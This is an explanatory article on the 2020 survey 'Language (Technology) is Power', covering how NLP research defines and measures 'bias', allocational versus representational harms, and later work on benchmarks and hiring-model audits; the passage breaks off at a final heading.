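# "Language (Technology) is Power": the 2020 critical survey of research on bias in language technology

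## The survey and the two kinds of harm it distinguishes

*Language (Technology) is Power* is a critical survey of research on "bias" in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate or generate human language. Su Lin Blodgett, Solon Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Hanna Wallach wrote it and presented it in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. They read 146 papers and compared the problem the researchers said they were addressing in each with the quantitative method they proposed. The problem and the method often did not match, and many researchers never stated what harm they had in mind.

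The survey followed what Blodgett and colleagues, in their conference talk, called a wave of research on bias. They considered this research vital because it had shown that NLP systems behave in troubling ways, but they thought researchers had struggled to define "bias". In a summary for the press, they argued that while the term stays vague, the field cannot measure its progress, or even debate whether a "debiasing" method reduces a harm or creates a new one.

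### Why "bias" is already a value judgement

NLP researchers divide their field into tasks. In sentiment analysis, a program scores how positive or negative a text is. In toxicity or hate-speech detection, it scores how offensive a post is, often so that a platform can hide or remove the post. In coreference resolution, it works out which words refer to the same person or thing, for instance whether "she" in a sentence refers to the doctor or the patient.

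Many programs for these tasks rely on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near one another, so words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. The numbers work like coordinates, so one can measure how close any two words are. This closeness reflects much of the words' meaning, but also social history. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* explains that if most doctors have been men, "doctor" will have appeared more often near male names and will end up closer to them.

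Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan turned this into a test, the Word Embedding Association Test, which they modelled on a psychological test for unconscious associations. For any word $w$ and two sets of comparison words, say pleasant words $A$ and unpleasant words $B$, one computes

$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) \; - \; \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

where $\cos$ is a standard measure of similarity between two lists of numbers. A positive score means that the word lies nearer the pleasant set. One then compares the scores for two groups of words, such as young people's names and old people's names, and shuffles the words at random many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. Caliskan and her co-authors found many gaps too large for chance. Old people's names lay nearer unpleasant words than young people's names did, and female names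 lay nearer words for home and family while male names lay nearer words for careers.

One of their results is the first of three examples with which Blodgett and colleagues open the survey. In the embeddings, names associated with African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans do. The second example comes from sentiment analysis, where systems score sentences differently depending on which group's names they contain. The third comes from toxicity detection, where systems score tweets as more offensive when they contain features of African-American English, a rule-governed variety of English that mainly Black people in the United States speak. Researchers had described all three as "racial bias" and treated the label as self-evident each time.

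The three examples share a label but affect people differently. The public never uses an embedding directly, so whether it hurts anyone depends on what somebody builds with it. A skewed sentiment score affects the people a text mentions, while a skewed toxicity score affects the people who write, because a platform may remove their posts. If an engineer adjusts an embedding until both groups of names are equally far from unpleasant words, she has dealt with the first example, but the toxicity filter may still flag the same people's tweets as before.

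"Racial bias" can refer to how a system handles text about a group or how it handles text written by members of that group. A toxicity filter could correctly handle every sentence that mentions Black people and still penalise the way many Black people write. The claim that a system "shows no racial bias" is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers state which kind they tested.

The survey's thesis is that analysing "bias" is an inherently normative process. Calling a system's behaviour biased means judging it to be bad. That judgement needs reasons, and Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They call this normative reasoning. They put "bias" in quotation marks throughout because researchers use the word to mean different things.

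Defining bias statistically, as a systematic error in an estimate, does not remove the need for judgement. An embedding that places "nurse" near "she" may accurately record how people have written. The Gradient describes a scholar who counts male and female characters across three centuries of novels and would lose useful information if someone removed the associations between gender and occupation. A recruiter who used the same embedding to score how "professional" a résumé looks might give women lower scores because of their names. The numbers are identical in both cases, but they are used differently and affect different people, and no formula for measuring association includes those differences.

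### Allocational and representational harm

Blodgett and colleagues used a 2017 distinction between allocative and representational harms to classify researchers' concerns. Two of them, Barocas and Wallach, had helped to draw it with Kate Crawford and Aaron Shapiro. The four presented their paper, which Crawford lists as "The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning", to historians of computing at SIGCIS's *Measure, Model, Mix* in Philadelphia that October.

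The idea reached a far larger audience some weeks later, when Crawford gave a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias" at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Crawford was a researcher at Microsoft and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Nearly 8,000 people attended the conference in Long Beach, California, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*.

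Allocational harm (Crawford said "allocative") arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports her hypothetical example of a bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women. She also gave a real example, a risk-assessment tool that routinely rated Black defendants as more dangerous than white ones, so courts detained more of them before trial.

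Representational harm arises when a system shows a social group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Crawford's example was Google Photos, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. She defined such harms as occurring when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", and stressed that they can occur whether or not anyone withholds a resource, such as a loan or a job.

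The 2017 work also broke representational harm down further. Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin (2024), in *The Ethics of AI in Education*, list five types:

- stereotyping, as when translation software assigns genders to people according to stereotype;
- failures of recognition, as when a face-recognition system does not work for people with dark skin;
- denigration, which covers the Google Photos case;
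- under-representation, as when women hardly appear among pictures of chief executives;
- ex-nomination, where the majority passes as the unmarked norm and everyone else looks like a deviation from it.

These types can overlap in a single system, and later researchers have redefined representational harm more than once.

Crawford contrasted the two harms by how they unfold. Allocative harm happens at a particular moment, such as when a system refuses someone a mortgage, and an auditor can count the refusals by group. Representational harm develops slowly, through what people come to believe about one another, and is spread over many texts, pictures and viewers, so there is no single transaction to count. She thought this made it harder to formalise and track. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) suggest in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* that this difficulty may be why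 machine-learning researchers had largely neglected representational harm.

Neglecting representational harms matters more in language technology than it would in credit scoring, for example. The outputs of language systems can change what readers believe about a group, and hence the group's standing in society. These systems do not typically allocate jobs or loans, as Katzman and colleagues point out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), so a field that studied only allocation would miss most of what they do.

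Crawford also claimed, as Dobbe and colleagues report it, that the biases that cause representational harm are at the root of all forms of allocational harm. Her example was a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searching for names typical of Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement might move on to the next candidate. In that case, the association between Blackness and crime leads to the loss of a job.

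The example makes the causal path plausible but doesn't establish how common it is. According to Gizmodo, Sweeney documented a pattern in the advertisements and argued that employers *may* discriminate as a result. "All forms" is also a strong claim, and Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues say only that representational harms "often" lie at the root. One of their examples of allocational harm doesn't fit the stronger claim well. High-achieving pupils at schools in poor areas of England received lower grades because the grading drew on their school's average. The example would fit if the average counted as misrepresenting those pupils, but if any misleading number about people is a representational harm, the claim becomes true more or less by definition and tells us little about stereotypes.

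This matters little for the survey, because there is a second reason to care about representation, whatever it leads to. Crawford held that the stereotype of Black criminality also does damage outside hiring, by shaping how people understand Black people socially. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) cites her on this point, although it then models how stereotyping turns into allocational harm later in the process. Blodgett and colleagues take the view that representational harms are harmful in their own right. On that view, a study of stereotyping in embeddings can be justified without claiming that the stereotyping affects résumé screening. A researcher who does make that claim has taken on a different question, about who gets hired, and cannot answer it by measuring distances between words.

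### How the authors found their 146 papers

The survey covers every paper on "bias" in NLP systems that its authors knew of. They first searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main online archive, for papers with the keywords "bias" or "fairness" that had appeared before May 2020. They then excluded papers that used these words in unrelated senses, such as inductive bias (the assumptions that let a learning program generalise from examples) and media bias. They kept only work on social bias in written text, which ruled out speech recognition. They also excluded studies that used biased embeddings to measure attitudes in society, since those are not about the system's own behaviour.

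A keyword search misses papers that use other words, so Blodgett and colleagues also looked at the papers that their initial set cited and the papers that cited it. They then searched by hand through leading conferences in machine learning, human–computer interaction and the web, along with relevant preprints. This turned up nothing that the citations had not already led them to, which is decent evidence that the survey missed little of the work that the field itself regarded as being about bias. It could still have missed a paper on dialect and parsing errors that never used the word "bias" and that nobody in this literature cited.

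The largest group, 54 papers, dealt with embeddings, while 20 dealt with coreference resolution and 17 with hate-speech detection. The counts for all tasks add up to more than 146 because one paper can count under several tasks, for instance when its authors alter an embedding and then test the result on sentiment analysis. The focus on embeddings reflects the sample's date, just before general-purpose chatbots became the field's main subject. The survey therefore cannot show whether the same faults persist in work on newer systems.

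The sample also includes some of the authors' own work: papers by Blodgett from 2016, 2017 and 2018, one by Daumé with Yang Trista Cao from 2019, and three from 2019 that Wallach co-wrote. The survey is therefore partly self-criticism, which makes it harder to dismiss as an attack from outside. It also means that the authors sometimes sorted their own papers.

"Language (Technology) is Power" makes three recommendations based on its survey of the research. First, researchers should ground their work in the scholarship outside NLP on how language and social hierarchies (unjust distributions of resources and power) sustain each other, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. Second, they should state explicitly why and how the behaviour they call "bias" is harmful, and to whom, and be open about the values behind that statement. Third, they should examine how people use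 language in practice, starting from the lived experience of the communities that NLP systems affect, and question the balance of power between those communities and the technologists who build the systems.

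## How to classify a study of bias, and what the survey found

Blodgett and colleagues classified each of the 146 papers they surveyed twice, first by motivation and then by technique. The motivation was any description of the problem that prompted the work, including any reasoning about why it is a problem. The technique was the quantitative method proposed for measuring or reducing bias. Blodgett and colleagues used the same six categories for both and compared the results.

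Anyone can classify a single paper this way. It helps to write down the motivation before reading the experiments, because a reader who already knows what the researchers measured tends to read the introduction as if it were about that.

| Category | What belongs in it | Motivation | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | Unfair distribution of resources or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | Negative generalisations about a social group | 50 | 58 |
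| Other representational harms | Systems that work less well for some groups; text that misrepresents how common a group is, or denigrates it | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | A link between system behaviour and language features associated with a group, with no harm named | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | No identifiable problem | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys, frameworks and meta-analyses | Work about other work | 20 | 20 |

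Stereotyping has its own row, separate from the other representational harms, because the papers differed most clearly in whether they focused on it. Most of the papers that did not focus on it were too unclear to divide further.

The columns add up to 222 and 167, more than the 146 papers, because a paper can appear in several rows. Researchers may state several motivations, propose several techniques, or use one technique against several harms. Excluding surveys and frameworks, 33% of the papers had more than one motivation.

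### Two worked examples

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings that keep information about gender in one dimension and out of the others. Among the reasons they give in their introduction is that embeddings pick up gender stereotypes. They add that a résumé filter or job recommender built on embeddings may discriminate against candidates whose names suggest one gender, and that a search engine may rank male computer scientists above female ones, which keeps women from being recognised. Blodgett and colleagues therefore recorded three motivations for the paper: allocational harm, stereotyping and other representational harm.

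The experiments that bear on bias are narrower:

- The researchers measured how far occupation words lean along the line from "he" to "she" in the embedding. The average lean fell from 0.080 to 0.052.
- They tested which of four word pairs best matches "he – she". The old embedding picked a stereotyped pair such as "doctor – nurse" 10.9% of the time, and the new one 1.4%.
- They put the embedding into a coreference system and compared its accuracy on sentences where the pronoun fits the occupational stereotype with its accuracy on the same sentences with the pronoun swapped. The gap shrank from 30.2 points to 20.5.

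All three tests concern stereotyping, so the technique is classified only under that category. None of the tests involves a résumé, job advertisement or page of search results. To learn whether a résumé filter would treat women better, someone would have to build the filter with each of the two embeddings and compare which applicants each version lets through.

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) has a mismatch that is easier to overlook. The introduction mentions loan decisions and résumé sorting, and then systems that rate "utterances from one race or gender" as less positive. However, the test consists of 8,640 sentences that the two researchers generated by filling eleven templates with names and phrases such as "my mom" or "my dad". Paired sentences differ only in the person mentioned, so the test measures how systems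 rate text *about* a group, while the utterances described in the introduction are text *by* one. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note in their discussion of related work that they don't examine accuracy on text that different groups produce.

They ran the sentences through 219 entries to a competition and found consistent differences in most of them. Of the 46 entries that predicted anger, 21 gave higher scores to sentences about women and 13 to sentences about men, while 12 showed no significant difference. The differences were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

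The test doesn't include any use of the scores that could hurt someone, and Blodgett and colleagues classed the technique as a questionable correlation. The introduction did describe a case that could be tested, in which a customer-support system puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. Testing this would require the callers' own words.

### What the counts show

The widest gap is in the first row. Thirty papers, or 21%, have an allocational motivation, but only four have an allocational technique. Two of those four, one by Flavien Prost and co-authors and one from 2020 by Jieyu Zhao and co-authors, are listed in the appendix to *Language (Technology) is Power* as having a vague or unstated motivation. So only two of the thirty papers motivated by allocation also measure it. Six of the thirty are surveys or frameworks, which one wouldn't expect to contain a measurement,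 so two out of 24 is a fairer figure.

The first of the two is by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*. They were concerned with online recruiting, where software may have to work out a person's occupation from a web page before it can recommend them for anything. They collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, removed the sentence that named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. For each occupation $y$ they computed

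$$\text{Gap}_y = P[\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{female}, Y=y] - P[\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{male}, Y=y]$$

where $Y$ is the person's real occupation and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one. A gap of −0.25 for surgeons would mean that the classifier recognises female surgeons 25 percentage points less often than male ones.

They also proved that such a gap makes an existing imbalance worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and that the classifier recognises half of the women and three quarters of the men. A recruiter who relies on it then sees 10 women and 60 men, a pool that is 14% female instead of 20%. In their data, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation was 0.85 with the simplest of their three models, and still 0.74 after they deleted first names and gendered pronouns.

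The second paper, *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019), proposes a remedy. It penalises a classifier during training whenever the classifier's confidence in a person's true occupation varies with the embedding of that person's name. The classifier does not take the name as input, and training it requires no record of anyone's race or gender. On the biographies, this method reduced both the race gap and the gender gap with almost no loss in overall performance.

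Neither team observed an actual hiring decision, and De-Arteaga and colleagues write of "potential" allocation harms. But the researchers measured an error that would plausibly make someone miss a job opportunity, in the setting they said they cared about. All nine people who wrote the first paper also worked on the second, including Hanna Wallach, who co-wrote the survey.

Motivations and techniques match better in the stereotyping row, at 50 and 58 papers, but these totals also overstate the match, since only 34 papers appear in both of the appendix's stereotyping lists. Of the 24 papers that measured stereotyping without giving it as a motivation, 14 had a vague motivation or none. This suggests that researchers had come to use measures of stereotyping by default, whether or not they had said what they were looking for.

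Blodgett and colleagues report several further problems with the motivations:

- In 16% of the papers the motivation was vague or missing. May and colleagues, for example, wrote that embeddings implicate NLP systems "in scaling up social injustice", without explaining what the injustice is or how an embedding contributes to it.
- In 32% they found no apparent normative concern. Researchers often worried instead that a learned correlation would make the system less accurate.
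- In 16% the researchers named an immediate representational harm together with a distant allocational one. Usually they imagined a stereotype making its way into a résumé filter, and used this to justify studying the stereotype without measuring what the filter did. Work on embeddings was especially prone to this.

Papers on the same task also used "bias" to mean different things. In machine translation, one team objected that systems assign a gender to pronouns that have none in the source language, which may offend users. Another objected that systems learn stereotypes irrelevant to translation. Because the teams were concerned with different problems, their results aren't comparable.

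The techniques rarely drew on research outside NLP. The main exception was work on stereotyping, where researchers used the psychology-based Word Embedding Association Test and built measures around the "Angry Black Woman" stereotype and the "double bind", in which people find women who succeed at stereotypically male tasks less likeable than equally successful men. Nearly all the papers looked for bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked in its training data. Few examined earlier decisions, such as how to define the task. Cao and Daumé did, in a study of coreference systems built on the assumption that everyone is either a man or a woman.

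### How far to trust the coding

Blodgett and colleagues do not report how often two people working independently put the same paper in the same category. This matters because many of the decisions were close. For example, they say they would have classed one dialogue paper as vague without a single sentence elsewhere in its text.

Some entries in the appendix don't match the survey's discussion. The survey quotes Kaneko and Bollegala as an example of a vague motivation, yet the appendix lists their paper under stereotyping and questionable correlations. The survey also credits Kiritchenko and Mohammad with testing the "Angry Black Woman" stereotype, but the appendix lists their technique only under questionable correlations.

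Ten papers appear in neither column of the table. They were entries to a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same problem, in this case resolving ambiguous pronouns. Blodgett and colleagues thought it understandable that such entries do not discuss bias critically, and left them out of the "vague" count and the technique counts. This was lenient, since including the ten papers raises the share of vague or missing motivations from 16% to 23%.

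The figure of 32% for papers without a normative concern is harder to reconstruct. It equals 47 out of 146, so it probably comes from the "questionable correlations" row. But 32 of those 47 papers are also listed under some harm, so they do include a normative concern. In the lists, 15 papers have a questionable correlation as their only motivation and 23 are vague. Together they make up 26% of the sample, or 33% with the ten shared-task papers. "About a third" is therefore still accurate, though perhaps not for the reason the survey gives.

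The most consequential choice is how to classify systems that work less well for some groups. The survey counts such unequal performance as a representational harm. The gap that De-Arteaga and colleagues computed is also a difference in performance, but it counts as allocational because the task is close to recruiting. One could argue that a translation tool or search engine that fails for speakers of some dialect deprives them of a useful service, which would make that harm allocational too. Many of the 43 techniques in the third row might then move to the first, along with many of the 52 motivations. The mismatch might remain, but the counts would no longer be 30 and 4. The examples of mismatch don't depend on this choice, since Zhao and colleagues did not test a résumé filter.

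### Whether practice has changed since 2020

The survey was cited more than 1,400 times in under five years, according to *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025). It is also used in a university seminar described in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025). Students in the seminar read one critical paper on a concept and use it to examine three recent studies. The survey is the critical paper for the concept of bias.

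Ghosh and Wilson's results are discouraging about whether researchers follow the survey's advice as well as cite it. They reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and language models, published over ten years at four leading venues or groups of venues, and found no working definition of bias in 155 of them (82%). Of these, 61 gave examples of biased behaviour instead. The other 94 equated bias with whatever a formula measured. One paper, for instance, defined gender bias in a set of retrieved images as the normalised difference between the numbers of men and women shown.

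Only 34 papers contained an explicit definition in words, and only three of those referred to the survey's call for one. Ghosh and Wilson found that researchers mostly cited the survey for its definitions of representational and allocational harms. The count of three may understate the survey's influence, since people can take advice without citing the source. But it may also be too high, because one of the three teams, in the passage that Ghosh and Wilson quote, says only that it considers both harms, which is more a statement of scope than a definition.

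Ghosh and Wilson conclude that researchers have not heeded the survey's call. That may be right, but their figures can't show whether practice got better or worse, because they give no separate rates for the years before and after 2020. Their abstract says that 94 of the 155 papers without a definition date from the past five years, but they don't say how many of the 34 papers with a definition do. The share without a definition fell from 100% to 73% if all 34 are recent, but rose from 66% to 97% if only the three that cite the survey's call are recent.

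Even the figure of 94 is uncertain. In their introduction, Ghosh and Wilson write that "74 of these 136" papers are recent, and 94 is also the number of papers with a purely mathematical definition, so they may have confused the two figures. The five-year window is a poor test of influence anyway, because it includes a translation paper by Saunders and Byrne that the survey quotes and that came out at the same 2020 conference as the survey.

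The survey's other findings fit its warning that researchers may measure what is convenient instead of what matters most. Of the 189 papers, 151 address gender bias, and 138 of those treat gender as binary. Researchers often explained this by saying that labelled data existed only for men and women.

In a smaller review from December 2025, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari found a concrete definition of bias in 75% of 20 papers from that year on cultural bias in language technology. That is much higher than Ghosh and Wilson's 18%, but the two reviews count different things. Bhandari accepted any concrete definition, and a measured gap in performance could qualify. One team, for example, defined Western bias as the difference between a model's scores on Western and East Asian images. Ghosh and Wilson would probably have classed that as a purely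 mathematical definition, and so put it among the 155. Bhandari's example of a well-defined bias is a passage in which researchers say they will compare a model's scores for British and Indian job interviews. The passage describes an experiment but leaves open which differences in score would be unfair.

The sample is also weak. Bhandari wrote the review alone as a course project and picked papers for relevance until there were enough to support an analysis, so they may not be typical even of work on culture. With only 20 papers, each one shifts a percentage by five points.

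Bhandari also counted the papers that gave normative reasoning, which is closer to what the survey asked for. Although most of the 20 papers said what they were measuring, only nine (45%) gave a clear reason why the behaviour they studied was bad. The same share used techniques grounded in literature outside NLP, and 35% gave a specific example of how the bias could hurt someone.

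## How to state a harm and choose a measure that fits it

The second recommendation in *Language (Technology) is Power* is that researchers write down why a behaviour is harmful and which social values that judgement rests on, even if those values seem obvious. The paper breaks this down into questions that researchers can answer before choosing a measure and readers can use to assess a finished study. In an invented example, an employer has a language model score résumés and then interviews the applicants with the highest scores.

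| Question | An answer for the résumé ranker |
|---|---|
| Which behaviour counts as "bias"? | The model gives a résumé a lower score under a woman's name than under a man's. |
| What might the source be? | The data, if the model learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men, or the task definition, if "a good applicant" means one who resembles past hires. |
| In what way is it harmful? | Women lose interviews, which is an allocational harm. |
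| Harmful to whom? | Women whose résumés would have earned an interview under a man's name. |
| Why is it harmful? | Nobody gets the job without an interview, and a name has no bearing on how well someone would do the work. |
| Which social values does this rest on? | People with equal qualifications deserve an equal chance. |

The last row determines what counts as a harm. Suppose the model also lowers the score of any résumé with a gap in employment. If more women than men in the pool have taken time off to raise children, fewer women get interviews, even though swapping the names doesn't change the scores. A researcher who thinks raising children shouldn't hurt anyone's career would call this a harm, though she couldn't find it by swapping names, while one who only wants identical résumés to get identical scores would not. The two could agree on every number and still publish opposite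 verdicts on the same ranker, and readers could only tell why if both had stated their values.

### Allocational harm: measure who gets selected

Applicants stand to gain or lose an interview when a system ranks them for a job. A common way to test such a system is to compare the average scores of two groups, but averages can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose three people from group A score 9, 5 and 4, and three from group B score 7, 6 and 5. Both groups average 6, but if the top three scorers get interviews, one is from group A and two are from group B.

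| Interviews available | Who gets them | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 9 from A | 1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| 3 | the 9 from A, the 7 and 6 from B | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

The same scores favour A when there is one interview and B when there are three. The gap in average scores is zero in both cases.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested how well such averages predict selection. They asked ten language models whether candidates for four jobs were a good fit, based on their résumés, and used the probability of "yes" as each candidate's score. The name on each résumé signalled one of eight combinations of gender and race. They then simulated 1,800 hiring rounds, each with one candidate from every combination, and recorded whom each model's scores would have selected. In a second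 task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten Asian countries and territories.

For the résumés, the average score gap hardly predicted the gap in selection rates. The correlation was 0.13, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. It stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 however many candidates the simulated employer chose, from one to five. Another measure, rank-biserial correlation, reached 0.86. To compute it, one pairs every member of A with every member of B and takes

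$$RB = f - u$$

where $f$ is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the person from A higher, and $u$ is the share in which it ranks the person from B higher.

Averages worked well for the essays, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.94 for the rank-biserial measure. Cyberey and colleagues think the spread of the scores may explain why averages worked less well for the résumés. Most résumé scores were near the top of the range, with a few far below, and a few very low scores can lower a group's average without changing who ranks first. When the researchers used averages to rank the ten models by fairness, models with large gaps in selection often appeared fair.

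The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones. The comparison also favored the rank-biserial measure, which depends only on the order of the candidates, as selection does. The measure can still miss the effect of a quota. In the invented example, people from A win three of the nine pairs, lose five and tie one, which gives 3/9 − 5/9 = −2/9. That suggests an advantage for B, which is correct if the employer interviews three people but wrong if it interviews one. An auditor who knows how many people the employer will interview should compute the selection rates at that number. The rank-biserial measure is more useful when the number is unknown.

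Regulators use selection rates too. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), the US "four-fifths rule" compares them across groups, and New York City requires audits of certain hiring tools to report the ratios between them. But a raw selection rate doesn't account for qualifications, and the value in the résumé table concerns equally qualified people, so the gap in selection rates among qualified applicants fits that value better. Cyberey and colleagues also computed this gap. For résumés, the average score was no better at predicting it, with a correlation of −0.02, compared with 0.88 for the rank-biserial measure.

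### Why representational harm counts in its own right

Suppose the résumé ranker also writes a one-line summary of each applicant, and tends to call women "supportive" and men "driven". "Language (Technology) is Power" would count this as a harm in itself, even if no woman loses an interview because of it.

"Language (Technology) is Power" bases its argument on research outside NLP about what language does in society. People use language to label groups and pass on beliefs about them, and a label can also convey where a group ranks. The survey cites the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who argued that stereotypes of Black women in literature and the news media help justify their continued oppression. It also treats campaigns for gender-fair language, and against calling immigrants "illegal", as evidence that the choice of words affects a group's standing.

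This argument shows that demeaning language has bad consequences, because it helps maintain an unjust distribution of resources and power. That makes representational harm serious, but only because of its effects. To call it harmful in its own right, a researcher needs a further premise, for instance that being held in low regard is itself part of what is wrong with a social hierarchy, whatever it does to anyone's income. Many people would accept that premise, but it is a value judgement, and a researcher who relies on it should write it down along with the others.

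### What a salmon sentence measures

Representational harm is hard to measure, even when researchers take it seriously. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines four benchmarks, or standard sets of test items for comparing systems. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to an alternative. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a coreference system resolves pronouns more accurately when the pronoun fits an occupational stereotype.

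The title refers to an item in StereoSet. The item gives the model a sentence in which someone says they like Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelt, and two continuations to rate. In one, an exchange student becomes the star of the art shows and drama performances, and in the other, the star of the football team. The item is labelled as a test for a stereotype about race, with the artistic student as the stereotypical one.

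The item has problems with both its construct, which is what a study wants to measure, and its operationalization, which is the procedure for measuring it. The construct is supposedly racial stereotyping, but Norwegians are not a historically disadvantaged group, and it is unclear which continuation a good model should prefer. The operationalization confuses nationality with race, and neither continuation has any connection to the opening sentence, which is about a fish. The spelling is easy to correct, but editing can't fix the rest of the item until someone decides which stereotype it should detect.

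The researchers checked random samples of 100 tests, and all 120 in Winogender, against a list of such faults. The share of tests with no fault ranged from 0% for the StereoSet tests that pair a context sentence with continuations, like the salmon item, to 58% for Winogender. For CrowS-Pairs it was 3%. Ignoring typos, bad grammar and similar slips raises the range only to 7% to 59%, so careless editing explains little of the problem. The researchers ran no models on the tests, so they did not measure how far the faults distort any particular model's score.

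Some of the problems lie in the design, so a careful clean-up would not fix them. For example, StereoSet includes a pair that describes a mother as either caring or mean. A model's preference for "caring" doesn't show a harmful stereotype about mothers, because the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than *fathers*. A test for that belief would need to keep the adjective and swap the parent.

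The scoring of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs is also odd. In both, an ideal model prefers the stereotypical sentence in half of the pairs. This score depends only on which sentence is more probable, so a model that would almost never write either one can get the same result as a model that often writes both. The score could also reward a model for producing stereotypes exactly as often as their opposites, which few people would choose as an explicit goal.

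### Whether the harm lies in the text or in its readers

Benchmarks of this kind measure only what a model writes or prefers. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) object that most definitions of representational harm are "behaviorist", meaning that they cover only observable behaviour. Chien and Danks define the harm as a change in how people think and feel. In one of their examples, an algorithm rates a loan applicant as a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant loses no resource but may come to think less of themselves.

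Anyone who adopts this definition has to study people as well as text. Chien and Danks suggest adapting established psychological questionnaires, such as scales of perceived competence, and giving them to people before and after they use a system. They acknowledge that constant surveys annoy users, that the people who answer may not be typical, and that some effects may take years to appear, by which time nobody can trace them to a particular conversation.

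Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), including Barocas and Blodgett from the survey, ran experiments of roughly this kind in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*. They showed 600 people pages of photo-search results that contained errors. Some participants saw errors that fit a stereotype, such as photos of women wrongly tagged "oven". Others saw the same error on photos of men, or a neutral error such as "bowl" on photos of women. The researchers found no significant differences in the participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour afterwards.

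However, when another 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found such errors, on a scale from 0 to 9, they rated the stereotypical ones 0.62 points higher than the neutral ones. The difference was 1.06 points among women and not significant among men. The errors would therefore count as harmful if judged by how people feel, but not if judged by measurable changes in how they treat others. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a single session is a weak test of such changes, because stereotypes may affect people slowly.

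A further experiment with 300 people showed that feelings alone can't settle the matter. For things people wear, such as lipstick, participants, especially men, were more upset by errors that broke a stereotype than by errors that fit one. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of these reactions came from a sense of threatened masculinity or from hostility to transgender people, and they argue that designers should give such reactions less weight. They may well be right, but their conclusion doesn't follow from the ratings. It depends on a judgment about whose distress counts and why, which is the normative reasoning that "Language (Technology) is Power" calls for.

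Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, start from the text instead. They borrow from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from what happens as a result. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and whether the salt arrives is a separate matter. Corvi and her co-authors, who include Hanna Wallach, treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as things that a system's output does, like making a request. The representational harm is the effect, namely that the output further cements a harmful social hierarchy. They define the three behaviours as follows:

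- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other people, and treats some trait as the mark of a genuine member. An example is the claim that gay men are not very masculine. Flattering generalisations count too.
- Demeaning takes power or standing away from a group by setting it apart from others, without making the trait a test of membership, as when someone calls bisexual people "messed up".
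- Erasure does so by ignoring differences that matter socially, as when someone denies that bisexuality exists.

With definitions like these, annotators can label a system's outputs and researchers don't have to recruit readers to study, which makes the work cheaper and easier to repeat. But the labels measure only the system's behaviour. Corvi and colleagues hold that the cementing happens when the system produces the text, so labelling could not disprove it.

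Corvi and colleagues' method also judges one utterance at a time. In their view, "Sally is terrible at math" does not stereotype women, because it describes an individual, who may simply be bad at it. This seems reasonable for a single sentence. But if a model often wrote this about Sally and never about Sam, annotators would still not mark any of the sentences as stereotyping, and only a comparison across many outputs would reveal the pattern. The researchers say they left such distributions aside.

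In the résumé example, the right measure depends on how researchers define the harm. If they claim that the software describes women in stereotypical terms, they can label the summaries and compare them by gender. To show that the summaries lower recruiters' opinion of women, they would need recruiters to read them. Readers also can't infer the claim from the measure. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman and colleagues sorted the ways of measuring fairness in image tagging into five categories and found four types of representational harm, with no one-to-one match between the categories and the harms.

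### What disagreement between instruments shows

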